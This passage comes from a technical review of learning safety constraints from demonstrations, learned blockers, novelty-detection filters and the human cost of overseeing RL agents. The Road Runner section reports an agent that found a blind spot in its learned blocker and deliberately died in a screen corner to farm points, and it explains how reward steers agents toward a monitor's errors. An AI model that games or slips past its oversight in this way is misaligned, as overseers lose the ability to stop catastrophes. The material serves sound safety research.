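Learning the tube is an advantage on the machine that produced the demonstrations. Engineers need the tube to build many kinds of safe controller, and they normally have to know the failure set before they can calculate the tube.

### When the label depends on a person or a step count

The theorem doesn't cover blockers and fear models, but their labels also mix the catastrophe with the time needed to avoid it.

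A blocker learns to step in when a person would. On the dry road, a driving instructor might allow one second to react, during which the car travels 20 m, and so intervene 45 m from the wall. The blocker's boundary then depends on the instructor's reaction time and beliefs about the brakes. On ice, it is still 55 m too close to the wall. A bolder instructor in the same car would have produced a different boundary. In Pong this hardly mattered, because the paddle could turn back at the last moment, so the tube was almost the same as the forbidden zone.

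A fear model's boundary depends on the fear radius, which is a number of steps. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a radius of 5 marks the last half-second before a crash. At a steady 20 m/s, that is the last 10 m, where a car can no longer stop even on a dry road. To cover the full stopping distance, the radius would have to be 13 steps on a dry road (25 m) and 50 steps on ice (100 m). The radius was also too short in the failed Cart-Pole runs.

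### Why the Ant's constraint worked on other robots

The constraint that Anwar and colleagues learned from the Ant also worked on a point-shaped robot and on an Ant with two disabled legs. The theorem predicts this kind of transfer when the constraint is learned from an agile robot. The true rule forbade every position below −3. If the Ant can stop within a short distance of that line, which seems likely for a small legged robot, its tube is almost the same as the failure set. The Ant with two disabled legs is less agile, but its policy was trained with its own dynamics, so it could learn to keep the extra distance it needed.

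The transfer to the point-shaped robot also depended on the researchers' choice of inputs. That robot has none of the Ant's joints, so Anwar and colleagues trained the constraint network again using only the Ant's x and y position. Without speed as an input, the network can't forbid a position only at high speed, so if the Ant ever walked slowly near the line, the network had to allow that position at every speed. Leaving out speed therefore removed much of the influence of the dynamics before training began.

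The constraint still mattered in the new task. The robot was rewarded for moving around a circle with a radius of 10, and about 40% of that circle lies beyond the line. But the tube and the failure set are probably so close together here that the experiment can't show which one the network learned. A better test would use a robot that needs a long distance to stop and include its speed among the network's inputs.

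### When a penalty can't replace a limit

A constraint is also meant to carry over to new tasks on the same machine. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers demonstrators who have different, unknown rewards but obey the same limits. Each limit applies to a policy's average total cost, with later costs counting for less. For example, a driver may have to keep total speeding below some level. Forbidding a state is the special case in which the limit is zero.

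Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning ignores the limits and looks for a reward that explains the behaviour, which can be unsafe. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between a slow action that earns 0 and a fast action that earns 2, and may choose the fast one at most three-quarters of the time. The best permitted policy chooses it exactly three-quarters of the time. Without a limit, that mixture is optimal only if both actions earn the same. But then choosing the fast action every time is also optimal, and it breaks the limit.

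Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen with any reward the method could infer. In some tasks with constraints, every optimal policy has to choose partly at random, which is never necessary in a task without constraints.

Adding the same penalty to everyone's reward doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a second driver, under the same limit, gains 4 from the fast action. A penalty of 2 makes the first driver indifferent, but the second still gains 2 from going fast and always does so. With a penalty of 4, the second driver is indifferent and the first never goes fast. One simple limit explains both drivers' behavior, but no single penalty does. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the rewards are known.

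### Building a safe set from several demonstrations

Their own method, CoCoRL, doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards. It summarises each demonstrated policy by its totals on a list of features, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose driver A totals 2 for speeding and 6 for following too closely, driver B totals 6 and 2, and both obey the limits. A policy that behaves like A half the time and like B the other half totals 4 and 4. Each of its costs is the average of A's and B's, so it must also obey the limits.

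CoCoRL allows every policy whose totals match some mixture of the demonstrations, then uses an ordinary constrained learning algorithm to find the best of these for the new task. A policy with totals of 5 and 5 might be safe, but it would be forbidden because the true limit could be a combined total of 8, which both drivers reach exactly. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that the demonstrations can guarantee to be safe. The guarantee requires only that the demonstrations were safe, and they needn't be optimal. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* describes this kind of approach as assuming that any unseen behaviour is unsafe.

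The limits apply to feature totals, so they still hold when the dynamics change. This is close to the second remedy that Qadri and colleagues suggest, but it requires someone to choose the right features. In the driving experiments, the features included an indicator for crashing, so the designers had already specified which event to count.

The first experiments used ten-by-ten grids with 20 goals and 10 squares that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL's policies were safe with the original goals, with new goals, and without the random moves present in training. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning produced safe policies. An idealised method that chose the best demonstrated policy matched CoCoRL with the original and new goals but was unsafe without the random moves.

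In a simulated junction, the researchers learned the constraints from cars turning left or right and then rewarded a car for driving straight on. They also learned constraints among defensive drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, the search sometimes found no acceptable policy, and the car stood still before the junction. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered their reward, but they ignored speed limits and the required distance to other cars.

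The guarantee is exact only if the feature totals are known exactly. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from recorded drives, and Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many it needs. For 10 features, 3 limits, 200 demonstrated policies and γ = 0.9, their formula requires about 47,000 drives from each policy to be 95% sure that no limit is exceeded by more than 0.1. The highest possible total cost in this case is 10. No group of human drivers could realistically supply that many drives.

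### Can the demonstrator's reward be recovered?

ICRL infers the constraints when the reward is known. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem of inferring the reward when the constraints are known.

They use the same choice between two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2 and a limit of 75%, but their expert also gets a bonus for behaving randomly. This expert would choose the second action 88% of the time without the limit, which holds it to 75%. An algorithm that ignores the limit infers that the second action earns only about 1.1 more than the first, because that difference alone would produce 75%. An algorithm that accounts for the limit can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1, because the expert would behave the same way whether it were 2 or 200.

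Without constraints, and with this bonus for randomness, the reward can be recovered up to a set of changes called potential shaping. These changes add an amount to the reward in one state and subtract a matching amount in the next, so they never affect which policy is best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the expert is constrained, the reward generally can't be recovered even this precisely.

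They also prove that a recovered reward must equal the true reward plus a constant to lead to the right behaviour under all slightly different dynamics and all constraint thresholds. Demonstrations can never establish this when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted. They can if the designer limits the reward to a combination of chosen features and neither potential shaping nor the safety costs can imitate any such combination. In the two-action example, no choice of features meets that condition.

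Demonstrations are most useful to ICRL when the demonstrators give up reward to respect a constraint. These results show that the same demonstrations reveal the least about what the demonstrators wanted.

### Separating the task from the constraint

When both the reward and the constraint are unknown, an algorithm has to decide how much of the behaviour each one explains. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, first infer one overall reward that explains the demonstrations. They then explain as much of the behaviour as possible with a task reward built from a few chosen features, and treat the remainder as the constraint. For a new task, they replace the task reward and keep the constraint. They set the constraint's threshold at the highest cost in the demonstrations, so every demonstrated step remains allowed.

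In one simulated task, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers tested it with three types of object in 6,000 environments, half of which had random start and goal positions. Its success rate reached 89.1%. With new objects, it was up to 72% ahead of ICRL, the next best method. ICRL performed about as well as some other methods when the start and goal positions resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate dropped sharply with new objects.

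Jang and colleagues explain this drop by showing that ICRL's learned constraint was strongly correlated with the task reward. It contained part of the old task, which interfered with the new one. Their own constraint was almost uncorrelated with the task reward. A real robot arm trained with the bar-shaped object could also carry a T-shaped one.

The separation depends on task features that the researchers chose by hand, which for the tray were the positions of the tray and the goal. If the demonstrator had also cared about something else, such as speed, the method would have treated that preference as part of the constraint. The method also doesn't remove the influence of the dynamics. If it learned to keep a bar a few degrees short of the limit because a bar needs that much room to recover, the same margin could be too small for an object that tips over faster.

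## Why do learned judgments fail on states the overseer never saw?

A learned judgment depends on the states in its training data and on the machine that produced those states. Saunders and colleagues saw this dependence lead to failures in Road Runner, the only one of their three games where the blocker did not prevent every catastrophe.

### Dying for points in Road Runner

The player controls the Road Runner, a bird that the Coyote chases. The bird scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, and it loses a life mainly by touching the Coyote. On Level 1 the bird can easily avoid the Coyote, because it only has to run away. Saunders and colleagues counted every death on Level 1 as a catastrophe.

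An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment on Level 1 and repeating part of it than by moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master. This trick was already known as the Score Exploit. A blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would have stopped agents from using it.

Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames, 800 times as many as in the blocker's training set, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still stopped the usual exploit, but the agent had found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker missed these deaths because the top of the screen looks different from other positions. In preliminary experiments, another agent had found different gaps in an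 earlier blocker.

The researchers then went through the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training set, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again.

| | Deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Blocker with the original labels | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

The figure for the original blocker is an average that includes the long period when it worked. The corrected blocker was 20 times better, but at its rate an agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

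It is unclear why the correction worked. If the only problem was that the corner was unfamiliar, better labels on old frames would not add examples of it. The wrong labels may have distorted what the network learned about deaths in general, or retraining may by chance have changed how it treated the corner. Retraining a second blocker on the uncorrected labels would have helped separate these explanations.

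### Reward leads the agent to the blocker's mistakes

Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as searching randomly for inputs that fool the blocker. The rewards make this search effective. The agent receives a penalty when the blocker stops its attempt to die, but when the blocker misses the attempt, the agent dies and earns the extra points without a penalty. In Road Runner, the penalty was already 15,000 points larger than the best score the agents achieved. A larger one would not have helped, because the agent receives it only when the blocker steps in.

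When the blocker raises a false alarm, the agent is penalized for a harmless action and learns to avoid it. Over time, the agent leaves the states where the blocker is too strict and spends more time in those where it is too lenient. A blocker that makes few mistakes overall can end up being used mostly in situations it gets wrong.

Earlier results from the same run support this explanation. The death rate had already spiked a few times, so the blocker had other gaps. The agent's score fell during those spikes, and they passed, but the deaths in the corner earned it points and continued.

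The blocker must also have a gap for the agent to find. The Pong blocker apparently had none, even when the agent was trained to seek the forbidden zone.

### What a perfect test score proves

Suppose a blocker catches all 120 catastrophes held back from its training. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹²⁰, which is 0.048 at p = 2.5% and lower at higher miss rates. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 2.5%. In general, catching all of n catastrophes gives a limit of about 3/n, so showing that a blocker misses at most one catastrophe in a million takes about 3 million test catastrophes with no misses.

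The 120 or so labelled catastrophes from Pong can't serve as such a test, because Saunders and colleagues needed them to train the blocker and set its threshold.

A 2.5% miss rate is high for a blocker. The trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes, so a blocker that missed one attempt in 40 would let one through about every 3,200 episodes. For a 95% chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 attempts, the miss rate has to be below about one in 195,000. Verifying that would take roughly 580,000 test catastrophes without a miss, and these would have to be separate events, since ten consecutive frames of the same death are hardly more informative than one.

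These limits apply only to catastrophes drawn from the same distribution as the test. Suppose the deaths a blocker misses make up one in 10,000 of the agent's early attempts. A test with 120 early attempts has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so the blocker almost certainly passes. Once the agent learns that these deaths earn reward while all others bring a penalty, they make up nearly all of its attempts. The miss rate rises from 0.01% to almost 100%, although the blocker hasn't changed.

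A test with 3 million early attempts would have contained about 300 of the missed deaths and exposed the problem. But if the early agent never reaches the corner, no number of early examples will show what the blocker does there. This may also be why the planning agent of Prakash and colleagues had catastrophes in Island Navigation even though its blocker had a perfect test score.

### Three ways to miss a catastrophe

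A classifier can miss a catastrophe for different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Why the classifier misses it | Example | More data | Novelty detection | Better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known catastrophe looks unfamiliar | The Coyote catches the bird in a corner that the training set hardly covers | Helps if it comes from that region | Helps | Help only indirectly |
| A new kind of catastrophe looks ordinary | A car skids on black ice that looks like a wet road | Helps only if it includes the catastrophe and some input that reveals it | Doesn't help | Don't help, as there is no wrong label to correct |
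| The overseer saw the danger and misjudged it | A person marks a fatal move as safe | Repeats the mistake | Doesn't help | Help |

Novelty detection measures how much a state differs from the training data. A detector can flag the Road Runner's corner without information about coyotes, and the agent can then avoid the corner or ask a person about it. The detector can also catch a new kind of catastrophe if the state before it looks unusual. But black ice looks like something the car has driven over many times, so the detector does not flag it.

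More data alone helps least with the overseer's mistakes. If a person wrongly believes that a move is safe, another thousand labels from the same person make the classifier more confident in the same error. Saunders and colleagues found some wrong labels in Road Runner and Space Invaders by checking the frames where the blocker's prediction differed from the person's label. This takes little effort and works for occasional slips, because the other labels are enough for the blocker to learn the right answer. It can't find a mistake that the person makes every time, because the blocker learns to make the same mistake and its predictions match the wrong labels.

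The Road Runner failure doesn't fit neatly into one row, because the corner looked unusual but better labels were the remedy that worked. A system may have several of these problems at once, and the success of one remedy doesn't show that the other problems are absent.

### Fear models and demonstrations have different gaps

A fear model learns from each catastrophe it missed, unlike a frozen blocker. With the method of Lipton and colleagues, deaths in the Road Runner's corner would have become training examples, but the agent might still have accepted the penalty in exchange for the points.

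A fear model is weak against catastrophes that have not happened yet, such as running off the screen in Cart-Pole for an agent that has only ever dropped the pole. Training may even teach the model that states close to such a catastrophe are safe. If the cart often comes close to the right-hand edge and turns back, those states go into the safe buffer, and the fear model learns to return 0 for them. It then gives no warning the first time the cart goes too far.

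According to Qadri and colleagues' formula, demonstrations leave gaps in places that neither the expert nor the learner visits. These are mostly places with little reward, such as the lowest-reward route in the three-route example.

Zhang and colleagues point out that training on expert behaviour alone gives little direct information about forbidden behaviour in other states. Their imagined trajectories start from demonstrated states and last a limited number of steps, so they add information only about states reachable within those steps.

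If a designer knows the form of the rule, an algorithm can use it to judge states missing from its data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues specified that a simulated robot must not go past some line behind it, so the algorithm only had to infer the line's position. The true position was −3.0 for both HalfCheetah and Ant. From a single demonstration, their method put the line at −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, which is too strict by almost 1. The earlier method ICSDICE, which also used recordings of worse agents, put it at −1.23 for HalfCheetah and −3.99 for Ant, which is too lenient by almost 1. Because the form was fixed, this one number determined which places were forbidden, including places the robot had never been. However, neither method could have represented an additional wall on the other side.

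### Measuring novelty detection on robots

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) measured how much novelty detection adds to learned failure labels in robotics. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, they trained a world model, a network that predicts from camera images what a robot's actions will lead to, and a classifier that learned from labelled failures which predicted states are bad. Their safety filter uses both to check whether the robot could still avoid failure after each action, and replaces the action with a safer one if it couldn't.

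The world model's predictions are unreliable where it has no training data. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid two regions, and the training data contained no drives into one of them. For a drive into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

Seo and colleagues therefore trained several networks to make the same prediction and measured how much they disagreed. The networks mostly agree where training data was plentiful and tend to disagree where there was none. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the outcome as it would a labelled failure.

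They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data contained 3,000 attempts, some of them failures. The table gives the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Failure labels only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
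| Novelty only, trained on successful attempts | 28% | 71% | 1% | 14% |
| Failure labels and novelty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

Failure labels and novelty detection each removed about a quarter to a third of the failures, and together they removed about half. The combined filter overrode the robot far more often, and in 8% of attempts the robot didn't finish. One attempt in five still ended in failure. The training data came from the same task and robot, so a larger change would probably be harder to handle.

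The result also depends on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. With a calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. With a threshold 0.3 higher, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. A detector that checked whether the predicted state looked unusual, but ignored the action, recognised 56% of the unsafe states. The world model had predicted familiar-looking states for unfamiliar situations, so the detector did not see them as new.

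Seo and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to guarantee a chosen error rate. Their held-out data contain only familiar situations, so the guarantee limits how often the filter raises an alarm in those situations. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, for the same reason that the 3/n rule doesn't cover a shifted distribution. Seo and colleagues also warn that the world model's prediction can be wrong even in a situation that counts as familiar.

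Gaps in the data can also make a filter too strict. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a world model trained without any examples of a robot turning right. The filter built on it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the collision, although the robot was able to turn right. With complete data, the filter's own safe actions kept the robot safe when it started in 240 of the 250 states where a perfect controller could do so.

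The variety of failures in training also matters. In *AnySafe* (2025), users can specify, while the robot is running, which failure a filter should avoid. A filter trained on a wide range of failures did about as well on new ones as a filter trained for one fixed failure. A filter trained on only a restricted set didn't generalise.

### Warning signs in the robot's own actions

Some detectors monitor the robot's behaviour for signs of trouble, which may be similar across very different failures. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's policy is also producing widely varying actions. Requiring both signs reduces false alarms, because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. The detector predicted 91% of failures. If failures could hurt people, the paper suggests raising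 the alarm on either sign alone, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sorts failures into erratic behaviour, when the policy's actions change abruptly over time, and lack of progress, when the robot acts steadily but doesn't solve the task. It uses a separate detector for each, and states that these categories "may not be exhaustive". Someone still has to think of the kinds of failure in advance, though two broad categories cover more than a list of specific accidents would.

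The best evidence that such a judgment can carry over to new situations comes from *ActProbe* (2026). This detector reads only a robot policy's sequence of actions and a description of the task, and estimates the probability of failure at each step. On tasks absent from its training, it was 9.0% ahead of the other detectors in ROC-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks failures above successes. It also predicted failures when a real robot picked up objects in new tasks. However, a lead over other detectors doesn't show how many failures it missed, and a robot that moves confidently towards a new kind of catastrophe may show no hesitation in its actions.

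### New patients who look like the old one

Dangerous states can look ordinary. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. The agent recommends insulin and meals. It observes blood sugar, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body, but not how strongly the patient responds to insulin. The same dose at the same readings can therefore be safe for one patient and dangerous for another.

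Each policy was trained on one patient and tested on nine others with the same type of diabetes. Performance was measured by time in range, the share of time that blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and by a risk score that gives the most weight to dangerously low blood sugar. The training targets were more than 80% time in range and a risk score below 5.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, and none of the seven met either on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm kept blood sugar in range only 37% of the time even in training, so its slight improvement on new patients means little. People set the safety limits in this experiment, so it doesn't test a judgment learned from an overseer. It shows that a safe policy can become unsafe when the limits stay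 the same and only the dynamics change.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts the patient's blood sugar over the next two hours for each likely action, and makes the agent less likely to choose actions with dangerous predictions. The predictions adapt to each patient using their recent readings, which carry some information about what the agent can't observe directly. For patients with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range from 79% to 93% for one algorithm and from 82% to 95% for another. For type 1, it raised time in range by an average of 6 points across the algorithms. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse, because it gave too much insulin for high blood sugar and then recommended food to correct the resulting low.

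The shield penalises actions whose forecast blood sugar falls below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast is too high by at most 10 with probability 95%, the shield guarantees that any action it permits keeps blood sugar above 70 with the same probability. The guarantee fails if the forecasts are less accurate than that on new patients. Penalised actions also keep a small chance of being chosen, and the shield stops checking forecasts when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, where small prediction errors made it overreact. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unreported meal or sudden stress could make the forecasts wrong.

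## Can the agent ask for help in time, and how much human labour does that take?

When a training set doesn't include a judgment, a person still has to make it. That person could keep watching until the agent has met every kind of danger. Saunders and colleagues calculated how long this would take.

### The cost of watching

They multiply three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time a person spends watching, and t is the time they need to judge one observation. ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of labelled catastrophes the blocker needs.

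The table applies the formula to Pong. The first two rows are cases from Saunders and colleagues. The third uses the rule that a blocker must catch about three million test catastrophes to give 95% confidence that it misses at most one in a million.

| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
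| Agent that already avoids the forbidden zone | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |
| New agent, with enough catastrophes to verify the blocker | 0.8 | 166 | 3 million | 12.6 years |

Labelling took only an afternoon because the new agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and it then attempted only one catastrophe in roughly 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 labels from an agent like that would have taken 600 times as long, because the overseer would have spent nearly all of the time waiting for it to attempt a catastrophe. Collecting the labels that would guarantee an agent's safety therefore takes more human time as the agent becomes safer. A careful agent may still need a blocker, since its caution may not carry over to other environments.

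Human oversight can also take a long time because the agent needs so many frames to explore. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with many rooms, some of which have ledges that the player can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which they consider faster than a person can go, watching would take 116 days without a break, or about a year of eight-hour days. At the Pong overseer's pace, it would take two and a half years without a break.

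An agent that learns faster would reach the ledges sooner, which would reduce the human labour needed. But it would also learn to avoid them sooner, leaving the overseer with fewer examples. To lower ρ, Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest using agents that explore aggressively at the start and run into many catastrophes while a person is there to block them. They also suggest training an agent in a simulator to seek catastrophes out, which would lower ρ too. A person could also explain why an action was dangerous, which takes longer per label but might let the blocker learn from fewer labels.

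### Calling a person only when it matters

The agent is far from danger most of the time. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take a break while the agent is in regions where the blocker is already reliable, and return when the agent is about to enter a new region. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person would return for each new room. If only 1% of the 100 million frames needed a person, at 0.8 seconds each, the human labour would fall to 222 hours, or about 28 working days.

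In some environments, the person doesn't have to be present. The program can block any action that might lead to a new state and send it to someone to judge later. This works in a game, which can wait for the answer, but usually not in a moving car.

For every new catastrophe, the program that decides when to call for help must either block the action or make sure that a person is watching. This only works if every new catastrophe looks unfamiliar. The program would call for help in an unexplored room, which looks new, but not in a familiar room whose floor has become deadly.

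Existing methods use the novelty of the current state, the estimated risk of failing from it, or both to decide when to ask for help. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa) describes an early novelty-based method by García and Fernández, in which the agent asks what to do once it is more than a set distance from every demonstrated state. ThriftyDAgger, an imitation method from 2021, uses both novelty and risk.

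An agent that asks for help based on novelty alone makes many unnecessary calls. A risk estimate avoids some of them, but it depends on examples of failure and is least reliable in new places. Even together, the two signals miss a new kind of catastrophe in an ordinary-looking state, so they don't meet the condition.

The agent must also call for help early enough. If the human driver of the car heading for a wall at 20 m/s takes two seconds to look up and take the wheel, this adds 40 m to the stopping distance. The car then has to call at least 65 m from the wall on a dry road and 140 m from it on ice. Even a perfectly accurate risk estimate doesn't help a distracted driver if it rises only in the last few seconds.

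### Asking after the mistake

The agent in *When to Ask for Help* calls a person only when it is already stuck. A classifier estimates the probability that the agent can still return to its usual starting states, and the agent requests a reset when this probability drops below 0.5. The person then resets the scene, for example by putting a dropped mug back within the robot's reach, and labels the states the robot has visited since the previous reset.

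Labelling a recording takes few judgments because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. The person only has to find the point where the states become irreversible, which they can do by binary search. They judge the middle state, which settles the labels for one half of the recording, and then repeat the process on the other half. A recording of 100,000 steps takes about 17 judgments.

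In a simulated maze with trenches that the agent could not leave, the method used 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, or about eight per episode of 500 steps. In a simulated running task it used about 8,700 labels, compared with 3 million for a method that labels every step. The agent requested 80 resets while learning to place a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

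Binary search works only when the damage lasts. In Pong, the paddle can enter the forbidden zone and leave again. If the middle state of the recording came after the paddle had left, the person would see nothing wrong, and the program would label the whole first half safe, including the catastrophe.

The method also suits only mistakes that a person can fix. A person can pick up a peg that has fallen off the table but cannot reset a surgical patient. After requesting help, the agent in the maze took random actions for the rest of the episode to give the classifier more examples of irreversible states. The researchers found this made learning considerably more efficient, but it would be unacceptable anywhere that further damage was possible.

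They also warn that the classifier may mistake irreversible states the agent first meets late in training for reversible ones, which delays the next request for help. A learned rule for asking for help can therefore fail on unfamiliar states, as a learned blocker can.

### Handing the operator's job to a machine

Labour also falls if training is so short that nobody needs to replace the overseer. Peng and colleagues trained robots that chose an action every 0.2 seconds, and a person could take over at any step. Fifteen minutes of training contain about 4,500 steps, less than a quarter of the roughly 20,000 observations in the Pong experiment. Each intervention also provided more information, because the person showed the robot what to do instead of only blocking its action. This works for moving along a corridor, but a danger that occurs once in a million steps is unlikely to appear in 4,500.

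*UniIntervene++* automates most of the operator's corrections. A scheduler network, learned during training, repeatedly chooses which of three controllers moves the robot: the policy being learned, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or a program that plans the task from ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper. The scheduler learns from the task reward, minus penalties for using either of the other two controllers and for taking a long time. At intervals, the system also forces the learned policy to work unaided, so that the scheduler can detect when the policy has improved.

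The researchers compared it with three other systems on one real robot arm, using five tasks that included inserting a USB plug and folding a towel.

| System | Source of corrections | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A human operator | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | A single demonstration | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | A recovery policy trained beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
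| UniIntervene++ | The scheduler and its controllers | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The last column understates the labour. In the longest task, moving a ring, training took 131 minutes and a person controlled the arm for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. The operator's job has become easier, but someone who has to be ready to take over must still watch for most or all of the 131 minutes.

Some of the human labour also moved to before training, because someone has to provide a task program that can already do much of the job. When the researchers removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tested this.

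The scheduler's reward has no safety term, so the scheduler learns which controller gets the task done, and the person with the override has to prevent accidents. The researchers report that people took over mainly in early exploration, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states, so the overseer's judgment matters most then.

### Asking for the right demonstrations

An agent that learns a constraint from demonstrations can choose which ones to request. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the agent picks a start and a goal so that the demonstrator's route between them will be informative about the constraint.

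The demonstrator is assumed to take the shortest safe route. A straight route shows only that the space along it is free. If the route bends around an obstacle, the point where they touch shows where the obstacle's boundary lies, and the direction of the bend shows which way the boundary faces.

The algorithm starts with a few demonstrations and fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. It finds the point on the estimated boundary where the model is least certain, then picks a start and a goal on either side of it, so that the shortest safe route between them should touch the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies this route, and the algorithm refits the model.

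With a simulated wheeled robot and three differently shaped obstacles, the model classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points correctly, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% when the algorithm chose its requests at random. For the third obstacle, that meant 11 wrong points instead of 127. With a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, accuracy was 99.19%, compared with 94.23% for random requests. Most of the errors that the method avoided were near the edges of the obstacles, where errors matter most.

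In the simulations, an optimiser computed the demonstrations, so they met the assumption about shortest routes by construction. Human demonstrators might not meet it.

The requests can be unsafe because the algorithm has to choose start and goal points before it knows where the obstacle is. Qiu and colleagues require the model to assign each point at least a 55% probability of being safe, or only 30% for some starting points. A simulated robot can start inside an obstacle without harm, but a human demonstrator would have to be able to refuse such a request.

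This method addresses a gap left by Subramanian and colleagues, whose confidence levels show whether an agent needs more demonstrations but not which ones. The method reduces the number of demonstrations, but not the work of giving each one.

### What a mentor can guarantee

Some researchers have studied the question mathematically. Their agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor shows the action they would take. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect. The aim is for the agent to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

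Plaut and colleagues first considered only avoiding catastrophe. At step t, the agent's action avoids catastrophe with probability μ_t, and the chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step survives 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. To reach 95%, it must be about 99.995% safe at each step. Most learning theory only requires the average loss per step to shrink towards zero as T grows, which would allow 1,000 fatal errors in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero.

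Their agent never observes these probabilities, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. They assume that what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let x be the current situation, x′ an earlier one, and π(x) the mentor's action in x. Then

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations, and L limits how quickly the risk can grow with that distance. If L is 0.1 and the situations are 0.05 apart, reusing the old answer adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

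This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, L is 1, and the agent may add a total risk of 0.1 over 10,000 steps. Each step may then add only 0.00001, so the agent needs an earlier answer within 0.00001 of every situation it meets. Covering the whole range this densely takes 50,000 answers, five times the number of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, an algorithm that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

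The agent can do much better if it knows what kind of rule the mentor follows. If it knows that the mentor brakes whenever the number is below some threshold, but not what the threshold is, it has to ask only when the number falls between the highest value at which the mentor braked and the lowest at which they didn't. If the situations are spread evenly and the threshold is in the middle of the range, the agent asks about 18 times in 10,000 steps and never makes a mistake.

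An adversary could still choose every situation from the remaining gap and make the agent ask for help each time. The proof therefore requires either that the mentor's possible rules are simple enough that even an adversary can't cause endless mistakes, or that no narrow range of situations comes up too often. In either case, the agent's total extra risk and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

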